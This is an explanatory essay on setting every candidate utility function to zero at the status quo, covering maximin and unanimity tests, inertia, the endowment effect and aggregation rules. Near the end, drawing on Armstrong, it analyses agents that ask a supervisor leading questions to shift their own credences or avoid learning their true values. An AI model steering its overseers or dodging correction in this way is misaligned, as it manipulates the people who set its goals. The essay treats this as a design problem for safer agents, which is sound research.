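# Setting every candidate utility function to zero at the status quo

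## Utility functions, their arbitrary zero, and setting it at the status quo

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe preferences, and designers of artificial agents use them to specify what an agent should pursue. The zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every number leaves the preferences unchanged, so a designer can set any outcome to 0 without changing how an agent with a single utility function acts.

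The zero starts to matter when an agent works from several utility functions at once, usually because nobody is sure which is right. To make a single choice, the agent has to compare scores across functions, so it needs a rule for aligning them. Status-quo normalisation is one such rule. It subtracts from each function's scores the value that function assigns to the status quo, meaning what happens if the agent does not intervene. The status quo then scores zero on every function, anything better scores above zero, and anything worse scores below. This subtraction can change which option the agent picks.

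### What the numbers represent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a person who ranks three holiday destinations, from worst to best, as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Any three increasing numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 900, can represent that ranking. Numbers that represent only an ordering (ordinal utilities) are of little use when choices involve risk. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better.

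Asking a person about gambles lets us measure the distances between outcomes in her preferences as well as their order. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If this happens at three quarters, and we give Amsterdam the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1, then Bangkok has the value 3/4, because the lottery's expected value is 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1. If a slim chance of Cardiff had been enough to match Bangkok, Bangkok's value would be barely above Amsterdam's.

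John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works for any set of outcomes, provided the person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- Her rankings never run in a circle (transitivity).
- When one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).
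- Blending two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never reverses which of them she prefers (independence).

Under these conditions, there is a function v such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of v, meaning the average of v weighted by probability. Such a v is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, and from here on "utility function" means this kind.

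### Two free choices: zero and scale

The values of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Every new number would equal four times the old one plus 1, and both sets of numbers would describe the same person's preferences.

If v represents someone's preferences, then so does a·v + b, for any constant b and any positive a. The expected value of a·v + b is a times the expected value of v, plus b, so a lottery that beats another on v also beats it on a·v + b. (A negative a would reverse the ranking.) Conversely, any two functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries differ only by such an a and b, because the person's points of indifference determine where each outcome lies relative to two reference outcomes, and only the numbers for those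 two can be chosen freely.

The constant b moves the zero, and the factor a changes the size of the unit. Temperature scales have the same two freedoms. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8, which changes the size of a degree, and adds 32, which moves the zero. The economist David Friedman draws this comparison in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, against a critic who thinks the two freedoms discredit the whole idea of measuring utility. The critic replies that temperature has an absolute zero. Friedman answers that one can still do physics in Fahrenheit, as long as one remembers that absolute zero is −459.67 degrees.

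Utility can be measured, as temperature can, but temperature has a physical floor, which gives sense to the claim that one thing is twice as hot as another. Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions singles out a comparable outcome for utility. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Carr) describes the usual assumption that value has no top or bottom and no privileged zero where badness ends and goodness begins. Permitted changes to the numbers preserve only the order of the options and the ratios of the differences between them. The step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it remains so in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, because the ratio changes when both are converted to Fahrenheit. Likewise, an outcome with utility 20 is not twice as good as one with utility 10, and a positive utility does not mean that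 an outcome is good.

This arbitrariness causes trouble only when there are two functions to compare. The same utility function describes any two travellers who rank the three cities the same way and have the same point of indifference for Bangkok. Yet one may be thrilled to go to Cardiff while the other only finds it the least bad of the three, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing in their preferences over lotteries distinguishes the two. Without some further assumption, it makes no sense to ask whether Cardiff is worth more to the first traveller than to the second, or whether the first would lose more by going to Bangkok instead.

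Comparing differences across functions (how much each traveller would lose) requires only a common scale, while comparing levels also requires a common zero. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, face the same difficulty when comparing theories, and Carr surveys several proposed solutions. Jacob Ross proposed finding two possibilities that are not in dispute between the theories and using the difference between them as a shared unit, which fixes the scale but not the zero. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same maximum and the same minimum within each decision, which fixes both. None of the proposals has become standard. Status-quo normalisation, unlike Ross's proposal, fixes only the zero.

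### Why a designer might keep several candidates

Writing down the right utility function for an AI agent is difficult. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, name this as one of two main technical obstacles to building AI systems whose behaviour serves their operators. The other is avoiding harmful side effects when the objective does not quite match what the designer intended. A designer who believes that the right function lies somewhere in a set of candidate utility functions, but cannot say which one it is, may do better to give the agent the whole set than to choose one.

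The second motive for using a set of utility functions does not depend on uncertainty. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a single function is problematic when a system must pursue several independent objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. In that case every member of the set matters, and looking for the one true member would be a mistake. The arithmetic below is the same on either reading, but the reasons for protecting every member differ. If only one candidate is right, a loss on a wrong candidate does no harm in the end, and the designer guards against it only because she cannot tell which ones are wrong.

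The proposal to set every candidate utility function to zero at the status quo comes from work on limiting how much an AI changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the aim of that work as a powerful AI that leaves the world largely unmodified even if its goal is simple or dangerous. Jessica Taylor made the proposal on 2 April 2015, in a post on minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI. She sets each candidate to zero for the case where the AI shuts down, and her agent would choose the policy whose lowest expected score across the candidates is highest. The agent therefore never expects to do worse than shutdown on any candidate. Taylor calls the rule minimax, though maximin is the more literal name because the agent maximises a minimum.

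### The subtraction

For a candidate v, the normalised function v' is

v'(x) = v(x) − E[v | status quo].

Here x is any outcome, and E[v | status quo] is the expected value of v if the agent does not intervene. Each candidate v has one such expected value, which is subtracted from v(x) for every outcome x.

The formula uses an expectation because nobody knows exactly what will happen if the agent doesn't intervene. If non-intervention is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 80 on v or one worth 120, its expected value is 100. Subtracting 100 gives the two outcomes scores of −20 and +20, so the status quo has an expected score of zero even though neither outcome scores zero. An option with uncertain results is scored the same way, by subtracting 100 from its expected value on v. The result is the option's gain on that candidate, or its loss if the number is negative.

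Within a single candidate the operation changes nothing of substance. For any two outcomes x and y,

v'(x) − v'(y) = v(x) − v(y),

because the constant cancels. All the differences stay the same, and with them the ranking of every outcome and every lottery. In the terms used earlier, normalising is the special case of a·v + b where a is 1 and b is minus the value of the status quo.

Subtracting the status quo's value also makes the original choice of zero irrelevant. Suppose two designers write down the same preferences on the same scale, but one of them adds 1,000 to every number. The status quo's value also rises by 1,000, so the subtraction cancels the addition and the designers end up with identical functions. Subtraction does not remove differences in scale. If one designer's numbers are three times the other's, her gains will still be three times as large after normalisation.

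The subtraction does change how scores on different candidates can be compared. Before it, comparing an option's score of 104 on one candidate with its score of 13 on another is meaningless. Afterwards, a positive score on any candidate means the option is better than the status quo by that candidate's standard, and a negative score means it is worse. The sizes of the scores still can't be compared across candidates, because a gain of 4 on one and a gain of 3 on another are in different units.

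The designer also chooses the common zero rather than discovering it in the preferences. The status quo may be close to the worst possible outcome under one candidate utility function and close to the best under another. After normalisation, both assign it zero, and that shared value does not show the difference.

### Four options and two candidates

For example, an agent can leave things alone (option Q, the status quo) or carry out one of three interventions, A, B and C. It has two candidate utility functions, v1 and v2. Q scores 100 on v1 and 10 on v2, so normalising subtracts 100 from every v1 score and 10 from every v2 score.

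| Option | v1 | v2 | Raw minimum | v1' | v2' | Shifted minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (status quo) | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 104 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 130 | 4 | 4 | 30 | −6 | −6 |
| C | 96 | 60 | 60 | −4 | 50 | −4 |

The agent follows the maximin rule: it takes the lower of each option's two scores and picks the option where that score is highest. On the raw numbers it picks C, with a minimum of 60, even though C is the worst of the four options on v1, worse even than doing nothing. This is because the v2 score is the lower one in every row of the table, so the agent maximises v2 and v1 doesn't affect the decision.

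On the shifted numbers, the agent picks A, whose minimum is 3. It now rejects B because B loses 6 on v2, and C because C loses 4 on v1. The shift changes neither candidate's ranking. From best to worst, v1 still ranks the options B, A, Q, C, and v2 still ranks them C, A, Q, B.

The raw scores depend on an arbitrary choice of zero for each utility function. Adding a constant k to every v2 score while leaving v1 unchanged preserves both sets of preferences, but it can make any of the interventions win. The agent picks C when k is below 83, A when k is between 83 and 100, and B when k is above 100. Status-quo normalisation aligns the two functions as k = 90 would, since that gives Q a value of 100 under both. An agent that takes minimums or multiplies scores needs some such choice of zero, but one that adds scores does not.

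Setting the zero leaves the scale of each function undetermined, though in this example the scale doesn't matter. A is the only option with a gain on both candidates, and stretching or shrinking either scale cannot turn a gain into a loss, so A wins whatever the units. Adding a fifth option with gains of 2 on v1 and 20 on v2 would change that. In the original units, its minimum gain is 2 and A's is 3, so A still wins. If v2 is then written in units ten times as large, every gain on v2 is divided by ten. A now has gains of 4 and 0.3, the new option has gains of 2 and 2, and the agent switches to the new option, even though the status quo stayed at zero on both candidates.

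## Which outcomes count as improvements

Option A won on the shifted scores because it was the only option that gained on both candidates. The signs of the scores are informative even before anyone decides how to weigh a gain on one candidate against a loss on another. Two more options, D and E, cover the sign patterns missing from A, B and C.

| Pattern | Option | Gain on v1 | Gain on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
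| Gains on every candidate | A | 4 | 3 |
| No losses, at least one gain | D | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed | B | 30 | −6 |
| Mixed | C | −4 | 50 |
| Losses on every candidate | E | −10 | −3 |

Of options A to E, only A and D count as improvements. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Here, the candidate utility functions take the place of people. An option with at least one gain and no losses is a Pareto improvement over the status quo because it scores higher on at least one candidate and lower on none.

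Rescaling cannot change this verdict, since it never turns a gain into a loss, but it can change the sign of a sum. B's gains and losses add up to 24. If we write v2 in units a tenth of the size, B's loss of 6 becomes a loss of 60 and the total falls to −30.

The sign test is robust because it ignores the size of gains and losses. It rejects B for losing 6 on v2 even though B gains 30 on v1, and it would still reject B if the gain were 30,000. It also doesn't rank A against D, since A is better on v1 and D is better on v2.

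### Adding candidates

An option counts as an improvement only if it scores at least zero on every candidate utility function. Adding a candidate can therefore rule out options, but it can't qualify an option that already scores below zero on another candidate.

Suppose a change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss on each candidate, independently of the others. Half of all changes are then gains on the first candidate, a quarter are gains on the first two, and one in 2^k is a gain on all k. For ten candidates that is 1 in 1,024, and 99.8% of changes are mixed, with gains on some candidates and losses on others. For twenty candidates, about one change in a million is a gain on all of them. An agent with a thousand such changes to choose from has about a 62% chance of finding one that is a gain on all ten candidates, but only about one chance in a thousand with twenty.

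The chance that a change is a gain on any given candidate may be less than even. If the status quo is already good by every candidate's standard, most changes will make things worse. With an independent one-in-ten chance of a gain on each of ten candidates, only one change in ten billion would be a gain on all of them.

Assuming independence probably understates the chance of a gain on every candidate, because several attempts to describe the same goal tend to agree about a lot. Suppose the gain on each candidate is the sum of a part shared by all the candidates and a part specific to that one, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Any two candidates' gains then have a correlation of 1/2, and the chance of a gain on all k candidates is 1/(k+1). For ten candidates that is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 under independence. (Every gain is positive exactly when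 the shared part, with its sign flipped, is lower than all k specific parts. This means it is the lowest of k+1 independent draws from the same curve, each equally likely to be the lowest.) With perfect correlation the chance is 1/2 however many candidates there are.

Negative correlation between candidates makes improvements rarer. If two candidates' gains follow bell curves centered at zero with a correlation of −1/2, the chance of a gain on both is 1/6, compared with 1/4 if they are uncorrelated. If two candidates are exact opposites, every gain on one is a loss on the other, so a single such pair rules out everything except options that are neutral on both. But a candidate that is the sum of two others rules out nothing new, because an option with no losses on v1 or v2 has none on v1 + v2. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to how restrictive the test will be. How much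 they disagree matters more, and if they disagree enough, an agent that acts only on improvements will never act, which is a central worry about maximin agents.

### Expected and realised improvement

B and C both fail the sign test, but a lottery between them can pass. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin and carries out B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. Its expected gains are

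on v1: 0.6 · 30 + 0.4 · (−4) = 16.4

on v2: 0.6 · (−6) + 0.4 · 50 = 16.4.

A coin flip between B and C gives expected gains on v1 and v2 that are both far above what A offers, and any chance of B between about 12% and 89% would give an expected gain on both. But the agent will end up doing either B, which loses 6 on v2, or C, which loses 4 on v1.

The main reason to accept the lottery is that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions rank lotteries by expected value. The lottery ranks above the status quo on both v1 and v2, so accepting it is better whichever of them is right. A rule that refused the lottery for the sake of the candidate functions would contradict the ranking that all of them give. Requiring a score of at least zero in every possible outcome would also usually rule out the status quo itself. The status quo is usually uncertain too, and some of its possible outcomes score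 below its average of zero.

The argument is stronger when the gamble is repeated. The economist Truman Bewley notes in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) that when lotteries with known probabilities recur often, their expected values approximate what actually happens. If the agent tossed the coin ten times and the gains and losses accumulated, the chance of a net loss on either candidate would be about 5%, compared with 100% after a single toss.

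One objection to the lottery is that the agent knows in advance that it will end up with something the sign test rejects. If the coin lands on B and the agent runs the test again before acting, it finds a loss on v2 and stops. So only an agent that can commit to the result of the toss can use the lottery.

The expected test also requires more information. We can tell that C is worse than the status quo on v1 from v1's ranking of the two, but to tell that the lottery is better, we also need the probabilities and the sizes of v1's gains and losses. If the loss from C on v1 were 50 instead of 4, the lottery's expected gain on v1 would drop from 16.4 to −2, though C's score would still be negative.

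How much the realised loss matters depends on why there are several candidates. If exactly one is right and it is v1, the lottery is a good bet, because v1 is the only standard that counts and it has a 60% chance of gaining 30 against a 40% chance of losing 4. If v1 and v2 are separate objectives that both matter, the lottery is certain to leave one of them below its status-quo value, and the designer may reasonably want a guarantee against that. Status-quo normalisation doesn't provide one, because it works with expected values. From here on, "improvement" means an expected improvement.

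### Preferences with gaps

We can apply the same unanimity test to any two options, without involving the status quo. One option ranks at least as high as another if it scores at least as high on every candidate utility function. This leaves some pairs unranked. For example, neither A nor D ranks above the other, and they aren't equally good either. Of the four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern imposed, this ranking violates only completeness.

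The converse also holds. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) what remains of the classical theorem when preferences may have gaps. For a finite set of outcomes, if someone's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, then there is a set U of utility functions such that

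p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here p and q are lotteries, and E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. An agent that ranks options only where all its candidate utility functions agree therefore has the same preferences as a single agent that cannot compare some options. The theorem does not determine what such an agent does when it must choose between two options it cannot compare.

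Bewley supplies a rule for that situation. He was formalizing the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A decision maker in his theory has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Each distribution corresponds to a candidate utility function. Bewley then adds the inertia assumption, which says that the decision maker stays with the status quo unless he prefers an alternative. The resulting rule is a strict version of the sign test, because an alternative must be a gain under every distribution.

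Suppose someone's distributions put the chance of rain tomorrow anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the status quo is not to bet. Buying a ticket that pays $1 if it rains has a positive expected profit under all the distributions only if the ticket costs less than 30 cents. Selling one does only if the price is above 50 cents. At any price in between, this person neither buys nor sells. Bewley's theory therefore predicts a gap between buying and selling prices. It also predicts that two people who disagree will usually not bet with each other, because they bet only if the lowest probability one of them gives the event is above the highest probability the other gives it.

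Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. Part of his defence is that inertia blocks a familiar form of exploitation. An agent that chose arbitrarily between options it couldn't compare might pay a small fee to swap B for C, then another to swap C for B, and so on. Under inertia, the agent makes neither swap, because neither option is better than the other.

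The status quo is harder to define for someone with a whole life to plan, and Bewley offers three versions. In the first, when an opportunity arrives that the person had given no chance of appearing, he changes his plan only for one that is better under every distribution. In the second, he can foresee new opportunities, but he uses them only if leaving them out would be worse under every distribution. Bewley proves that such a plan can also be one that no other plan beats, provided the new opportunities are suitably independent of the person's other affairs. The third version drops the unrealistic assumption of a complete life plan. The person makes approximate plans and abandons them only when he sees an improvement. In the first version, whatever he accepts becomes the new status quo, and moving the baseline after each step raises further problems.

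Pessimism alone does not produce inertia. Bewley contrasts his theory with one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a person also has many distributions but ranks each gamble by its lowest expected utility. Such a person readily buys insurance because it raises that minimum. Bewley's decision maker compares the same policy with remaining uninsured and may refuse it, because the premium may exceed the expected payout under the distribution that makes an accident least likely. Taking the worst case over gains from the status quo, rather than over levels of expected utility, can therefore keep people where they are. The raw and shifted minimums in the four-option table differed for the same reason.

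Bewley's evidence is thin, as he more or less acknowledges. He cites experimental work from 1985 by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that tends to confirm a gap between buying and selling prices for insurance against events of vague probability. Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which people avoid gambles with vague odds, don't support Bewley's theory, because it doesn't predict which gambles people will choose in them. Bewley also speculates that inertia might explain rigid wages and missing insurance markets.

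### Choosing among the improvements

Several options often pass the sign test as improvements. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok model the choice among them in two steps. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), they set out to extend the standard theory of rational choice to people who favour their current situation. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), their later paper, states the rule in a general form. A person who starts with x discards every option that is not appealing from the perspective of x, then picks the remaining option with the highest utility on a single function U. If there is no status quo, she maximises U.

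The first step becomes a unanimity test under a stronger assumption about status quo bias, which is that if a person would choose an option when it is not the status quo, she would choose only that option when it is. Under this assumption, Masatlioglu and Ok show that an option is appealing relative to the status quo when it beats the status quo on every criterion in a set, which a theorist infers from the person's choices. In the terms used here, the candidate utility functions determine which options are admissible, and a separate function is used to choose among them.

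A bad enough status quo has no influence in this model. Masatlioglu and Ok imagine someone with job offers in Boston and San Diego whose default is to decline both and become homeless. Both jobs pass the first step, so she chooses between them as if there were no default. But for a maximin agent that works with gains, the baseline can change the choice even when every option passes, because it determines how large each gain is.

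Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment that Jack Knetsch published in 1989 as evidence that people favour what they already have. About half of the participants who could choose freely between two goods took the first, but about 90% of those who were given the first good and could exchange it for the second kept it. Masatlioglu and Ok also point readers to critics of such experiments, but there is plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status quo bias in decision making* (1988), which introduced the term "status quo bias" to economics, found a substantial bias in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. The economist Pietro Ortoleva mentions similar observations for electricity services and car insurance.

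These findings are consistent with a unanimity test, but also with other explanations. A person may keep her current health plan because she can't tell whether another is better, because she dislikes losses, or because she wants to avoid the paperwork.

### Caution and the price of a mug

A related finding has produced a sharper test. People often demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. The usual explanation is that selling feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, propose instead that people are unsure how much a good is worth to them and act cautiously. Their model, Cautious Utility, gives a person a set W of utility functions over changes from a reference point, such as what she currently owns. Every function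 in W has the value zero at the reference point. The value of a lottery p is

V(p) = the lowest value of c(p, v) over all v in W,

where c(p, v) is the sure amount of money that is exactly as good as p according to v.

Suppose a cautious person is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. If she buys one for $1.50, she gains 50 cents if it is worth $2 but loses 50 cents if it is worth $1, so she doesn't buy. If she already owns the mug and sells it for $1.50, she gains 50 cents if it is worth $1 but loses 50 cents if it is worth $2, so she doesn't sell. She will pay at most $1 and accept no less than $2, although gains and losses count equally under both valuations.

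Her decision to accept or refuse a trade is equivalent to the sign test. Since more money is always better, c(p, v) is zero or more exactly when the expected value of v under p is zero or more. The lowest of these amounts is therefore at least zero exactly when p is not a loss under any of the functions. Cautious Utility also ranks the options that pass, by the smallest gain in money. Converting everything into money removes the differences in scale that status-quo normalisation leaves. This works because every option has a monetary equivalent under every function in W, but candidate utility functions in general need not share a common unit.

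Cautious Utility and the loss-aversion explanation make different predictions about who will show the endowment effect. If people show it because they overweight losses, those who show it most should also be the ones who turn down 50-50 bets to win or lose the same amount. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a study in which Jonathan Chapman and others looked for this relationship in four large representative samples and found no positive correlation. Researchers had found a mild positive correlation in two earlier studies with more specific samples. Under Cautious Utility, either pattern can appear without the other. The person with the mug, for example, shows an endowment effect but is indifferent to 50-50 bets.

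The effect should also grow with uncertainty about what a good is worth. In a review of forty-five studies, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that the ratio of selling price to buying price was highest for public and non-market goods, lower for ordinary private goods, and lowest in experiments with forms of money. Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick found that the gap shrank sharply when they told participants a market price between the typical buying and selling prices, and widened when the stated price was very high or very low. Loss aversion can account for these results only if the pain of losing a mug depends on what its owner has heard about its price.

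Other evidence counts against the model. People take risks for a small chance of a gain but avoid risks that carry a small chance of a loss, for example by buying both lottery tickets and insurance. The model rules out this well-documented pattern, while its dominant rival, cumulative prospect theory, easily explains it by letting people overweight small probabilities.

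## Ways of combining utility functions that depend on the zero, and ways that do not

The sign test identifies improvements, but an agent needs an aggregation rule to rank them, or to trade a small loss on one candidate utility function for a large gain on another. Such a rule turns the scores on all the candidates into one choice. The most familiar is a weighted sum with fixed weights, which leads to the same choices wherever the zeros are, so setting them at the status quo has no effect. Most other rules do depend on the zeros.

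### Why a weighted sum ignores the zero

Let w_i be the weight on candidate v_i, for example the agent's credence in it (its probability that v_i is the right one). If we subtract a constant c_i from each candidate, the total for an option x becomes

Σ w_i · (v_i(x) − c_i) = Σ w_i · v_i(x) − Σ w_i · c_i.

The last term does not contain x. Every option's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking stays as it was.

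In the earlier example, with a weight of 1 on each function, the raw totals are 110 for Q, 117 for A, 134 for B and 156 for C. The gains total 0, 7, 24 and 46. Each total is 110 lower, so C wins both times. With weights of 0.9 on v1 and 0.1 on v2, B wins instead, both before and after the shift.

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty use the same fact. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord study an agent that adds up each option's value across moral theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. They see no need to align the theories' average values, because only differences between options affect the result.

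### Rules that need a zero

Here is what happens to the same four options under other rules.

| Rule | Choice on raw scores | Choice on gains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | C | C |
| Highest minimum | C | A |
| Highest product | C | A |
| Discard options with a negative score, then take the highest sum | C | A |
| Discard options with a score below 5, then take the highest sum | C | No option passes |
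| Highest sum of −e^(−s/10), where s is the score | C | A |

The minimum depends on the zero because the constants determine which candidate has the lower score.

Ranking options by a product depends on the percentage change in each utility, and moving the zero changes those percentages. On the raw numbers, going from Q to A raises v1 by 4%, while going from Q to C multiplies v2 by six. The product also fails when an option has losses on two candidates, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Option E, which loses 10 on v1 and 3 on v2, has a product of 30 and would beat A's 12. An agent that multiplies gains must therefore discard options with losses first.

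A veto on negative scores depends on where the zero is, as does any threshold written as a number. A designer can avoid this by tying the threshold to an outcome, for example by requiring an option to be at least as good as Q on v2. Adding a constant to v2 then changes both sides of the comparison equally. But this requirement is equivalent to setting v2 to zero at Q and vetoing negative scores.

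The last rule in the table applies a concave transformation, a curve that flattens as scores rise, so that each extra point counts for less than the one before. Designers use this to favour options that do reasonably well on every candidate over options that do very well on one. A candidate's influence depends on where its score falls on the curve. At a raw score of 100, v1 is on the flat part, so changes in it hardly affect the total. Subtracting 100 from v1 and 10 from v2 moves both to the same part of the curve, which multiplies v1's influence relative to v2's by e^9, or about 8,100.

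### When the zero affects a sum after all

The proof assumed fixed weights. The designer could instead scale each candidate utility function so that its best available gain over the status quo counts as 1. The best gain is 30 on v1 and 50 on v2, so the weights are 1/30 and 1/50, and B narrowly beats C by 0.88 to 0.87. If E were the baseline, the best gains would be 40 and 53, and C would beat B by 1.15 to 0.94. The subtracted constants still cancel in both cases, but the baseline now affects the result because it determines the weights.

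The zero can also matter when the weights are credences and the agent's own acts can change them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analyses agents that learn their values from people while they work. His agent scores an act by averaging over the worlds it might lead to. In each world it adds up the candidates' values, weighted by the credence it would have in each candidate there. Adding a constant c_i to every value of v_i raises the score of an act a by

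Σ c_i · E[credence in v_i after a].

If every act leads to the same expected credences, this sum is the same for every act and cancels. Otherwise, the agent can raise its score by shifting its credences towards a candidate with a large constant.

An agent that divides its credence evenly between the raw v1 and v2 scores doing nothing at 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 10 = 55. If it can ask its supervisor a leading question that is sure to raise its credence in v1 to 90%, doing nothing afterwards scores 91. The agent gains 36 points by changing its credences, although the world is no better by either function. Setting both functions to zero at the status quo removes this gain.

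Status-quo normalisation does not remove every incentive to steer, though. Armstrong imagines an agent that is evenly split between a function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it foresees that if it asks which function is right, the answer will be cake. If it asks, it bakes a cake and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split, causes three deaths and scores 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. Both functions are already zero at the status quo, where the agent makes nothing, so normalising them there changes nothing. If we instead add a constant c to the cake function, asking scores 1 + c and not asking scores 1.5 + c/2, so the agent asks whenever c is above 1.

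Armstrong's remedy is to require that no act change the expected credence in any candidate, a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Asking an honest question can satisfy this condition. If the agent thinks the answers "cake" and "death" equally likely, the answer will move its credence in cake to 0 or 1, but its expected credence stays at 0.5. When the condition holds, the constants cancel, whatever they are. If some act can shift the expected credences, then for some choices of constants they will not cancel. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord rule out the problem by assuming that credences in theories are independent of credences in options.

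The condition stops the constants from affecting the agent's choices, but Armstrong shows that an agent that satisfies it can still have reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. If it learns that the right value is the hard one, it will make only one of whatever is right and score 1. So it prefers not to learn this, even though its expected credence in cake is 0.5 either way. To rule this out, Armstrong requires expected credences to be conserved conditional on any fact. He doesn't know how to build such an agent, and he suspects the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

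Armstrong's second proposal uses constants to cancel the incentive. When the agent switches from a function u to a function v, its score becomes v, minus the value of v it expects after switching, plus the value of u it would have expected without the switch. Suppose u counts deaths and v counts cakes. An agent that expected to cause three deaths under u, and expects to bake one cake under v, scores the number of cakes minus 1 plus 3. It expects a score of 3 either way, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage the switch. This resembles status-quo normalisation, but it subtracts the value of v the agent expects to achieve, rather than the value v would have if the agent did nothing. Armstrong notes the drawback that the agent will give up anything it may value in future for a tiny gain by its current standard.

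### What each rule has to compare

Economists studied these rules as ways to combine different people's utilities. Kenneth Arrow started the subject in 1951 from the position that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024). He proved that no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet a short list of apparently mild conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen widened the framework to include rules that use utility numbers, with an explicit statement of which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful.

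If a comparison is meaningless, the rule must give the same ranking after any change to the numbers that alters only that comparison. For instance, if we cannot compare levels of utility across functions, then adding a different constant to each function must leave the final ranking as it was. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used such requirements to characterise two rules. Both rules satisfy three further conditions:

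- The ranking of two options depends only on the scores of those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- An option that scores higher on some functions and lower on none ranks higher (strong Pareto).
- Swapping the functions' names makes no difference (anonymity).

Suppose we can add a different constant to each utility function, but all the functions share a unit. Gains are then comparable across functions, but levels are not. Within this framework, the unweighted sum is the only rule that doesn't depend on where the zeros are set. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) adds that weighted sums also qualify if we drop anonymity and require only that no single function determine the ranking, though other considerations can break ties between equal totals.

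d'Aspremont and Gevers consider the case where levels can be compared across utility functions but gains cannot. They add two conditions: the rule must ignore functions that give every option the same score, and it must meet a minimal requirement of fairness. The only rule left is leximin, which compares options by their lowest score and breaks ties by the next lowest. Adding the scores does not work in this case because stretching the top of the scale for every function preserves all comparisons of level but can change which total is higher.

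| What means the same across functions | Changes to the numbers that must not matter | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | A separate constant for each function, one shared factor | Sum |
| Levels | The same increasing transformation of every function | Leximin |
| Nothing | A separate constant and factor for each function | One function dictates |

Another of their results seems to rule out status-quo normalisation, which gives the candidates a common zero but no common unit. They prove that a common zero with separate units is equivalent to having no comparisons at all, so the only rules left are dictatorships. This is because the common zero can move in their setting. If we add 1 to every function and then multiply one by 2 and another by 3, what was zero on both becomes 2 on the first and 3 on the second, so the functions no longer have a common zero.

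Status-quo normalisation avoids this by attaching the zero to a particular outcome. Q scores zero whatever units the designer uses. However, the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the ranking of two options now depends on a third. Suppose Q had scored 90 on v1 instead of 100. A's gains would be 14 and 3, C's would be 6 and 50, and a maximin agent would switch from A to C, although the scores of A and C have not changed. The benefit is that a maximin agent that works with gains needs only a common unit, not comparable levels.

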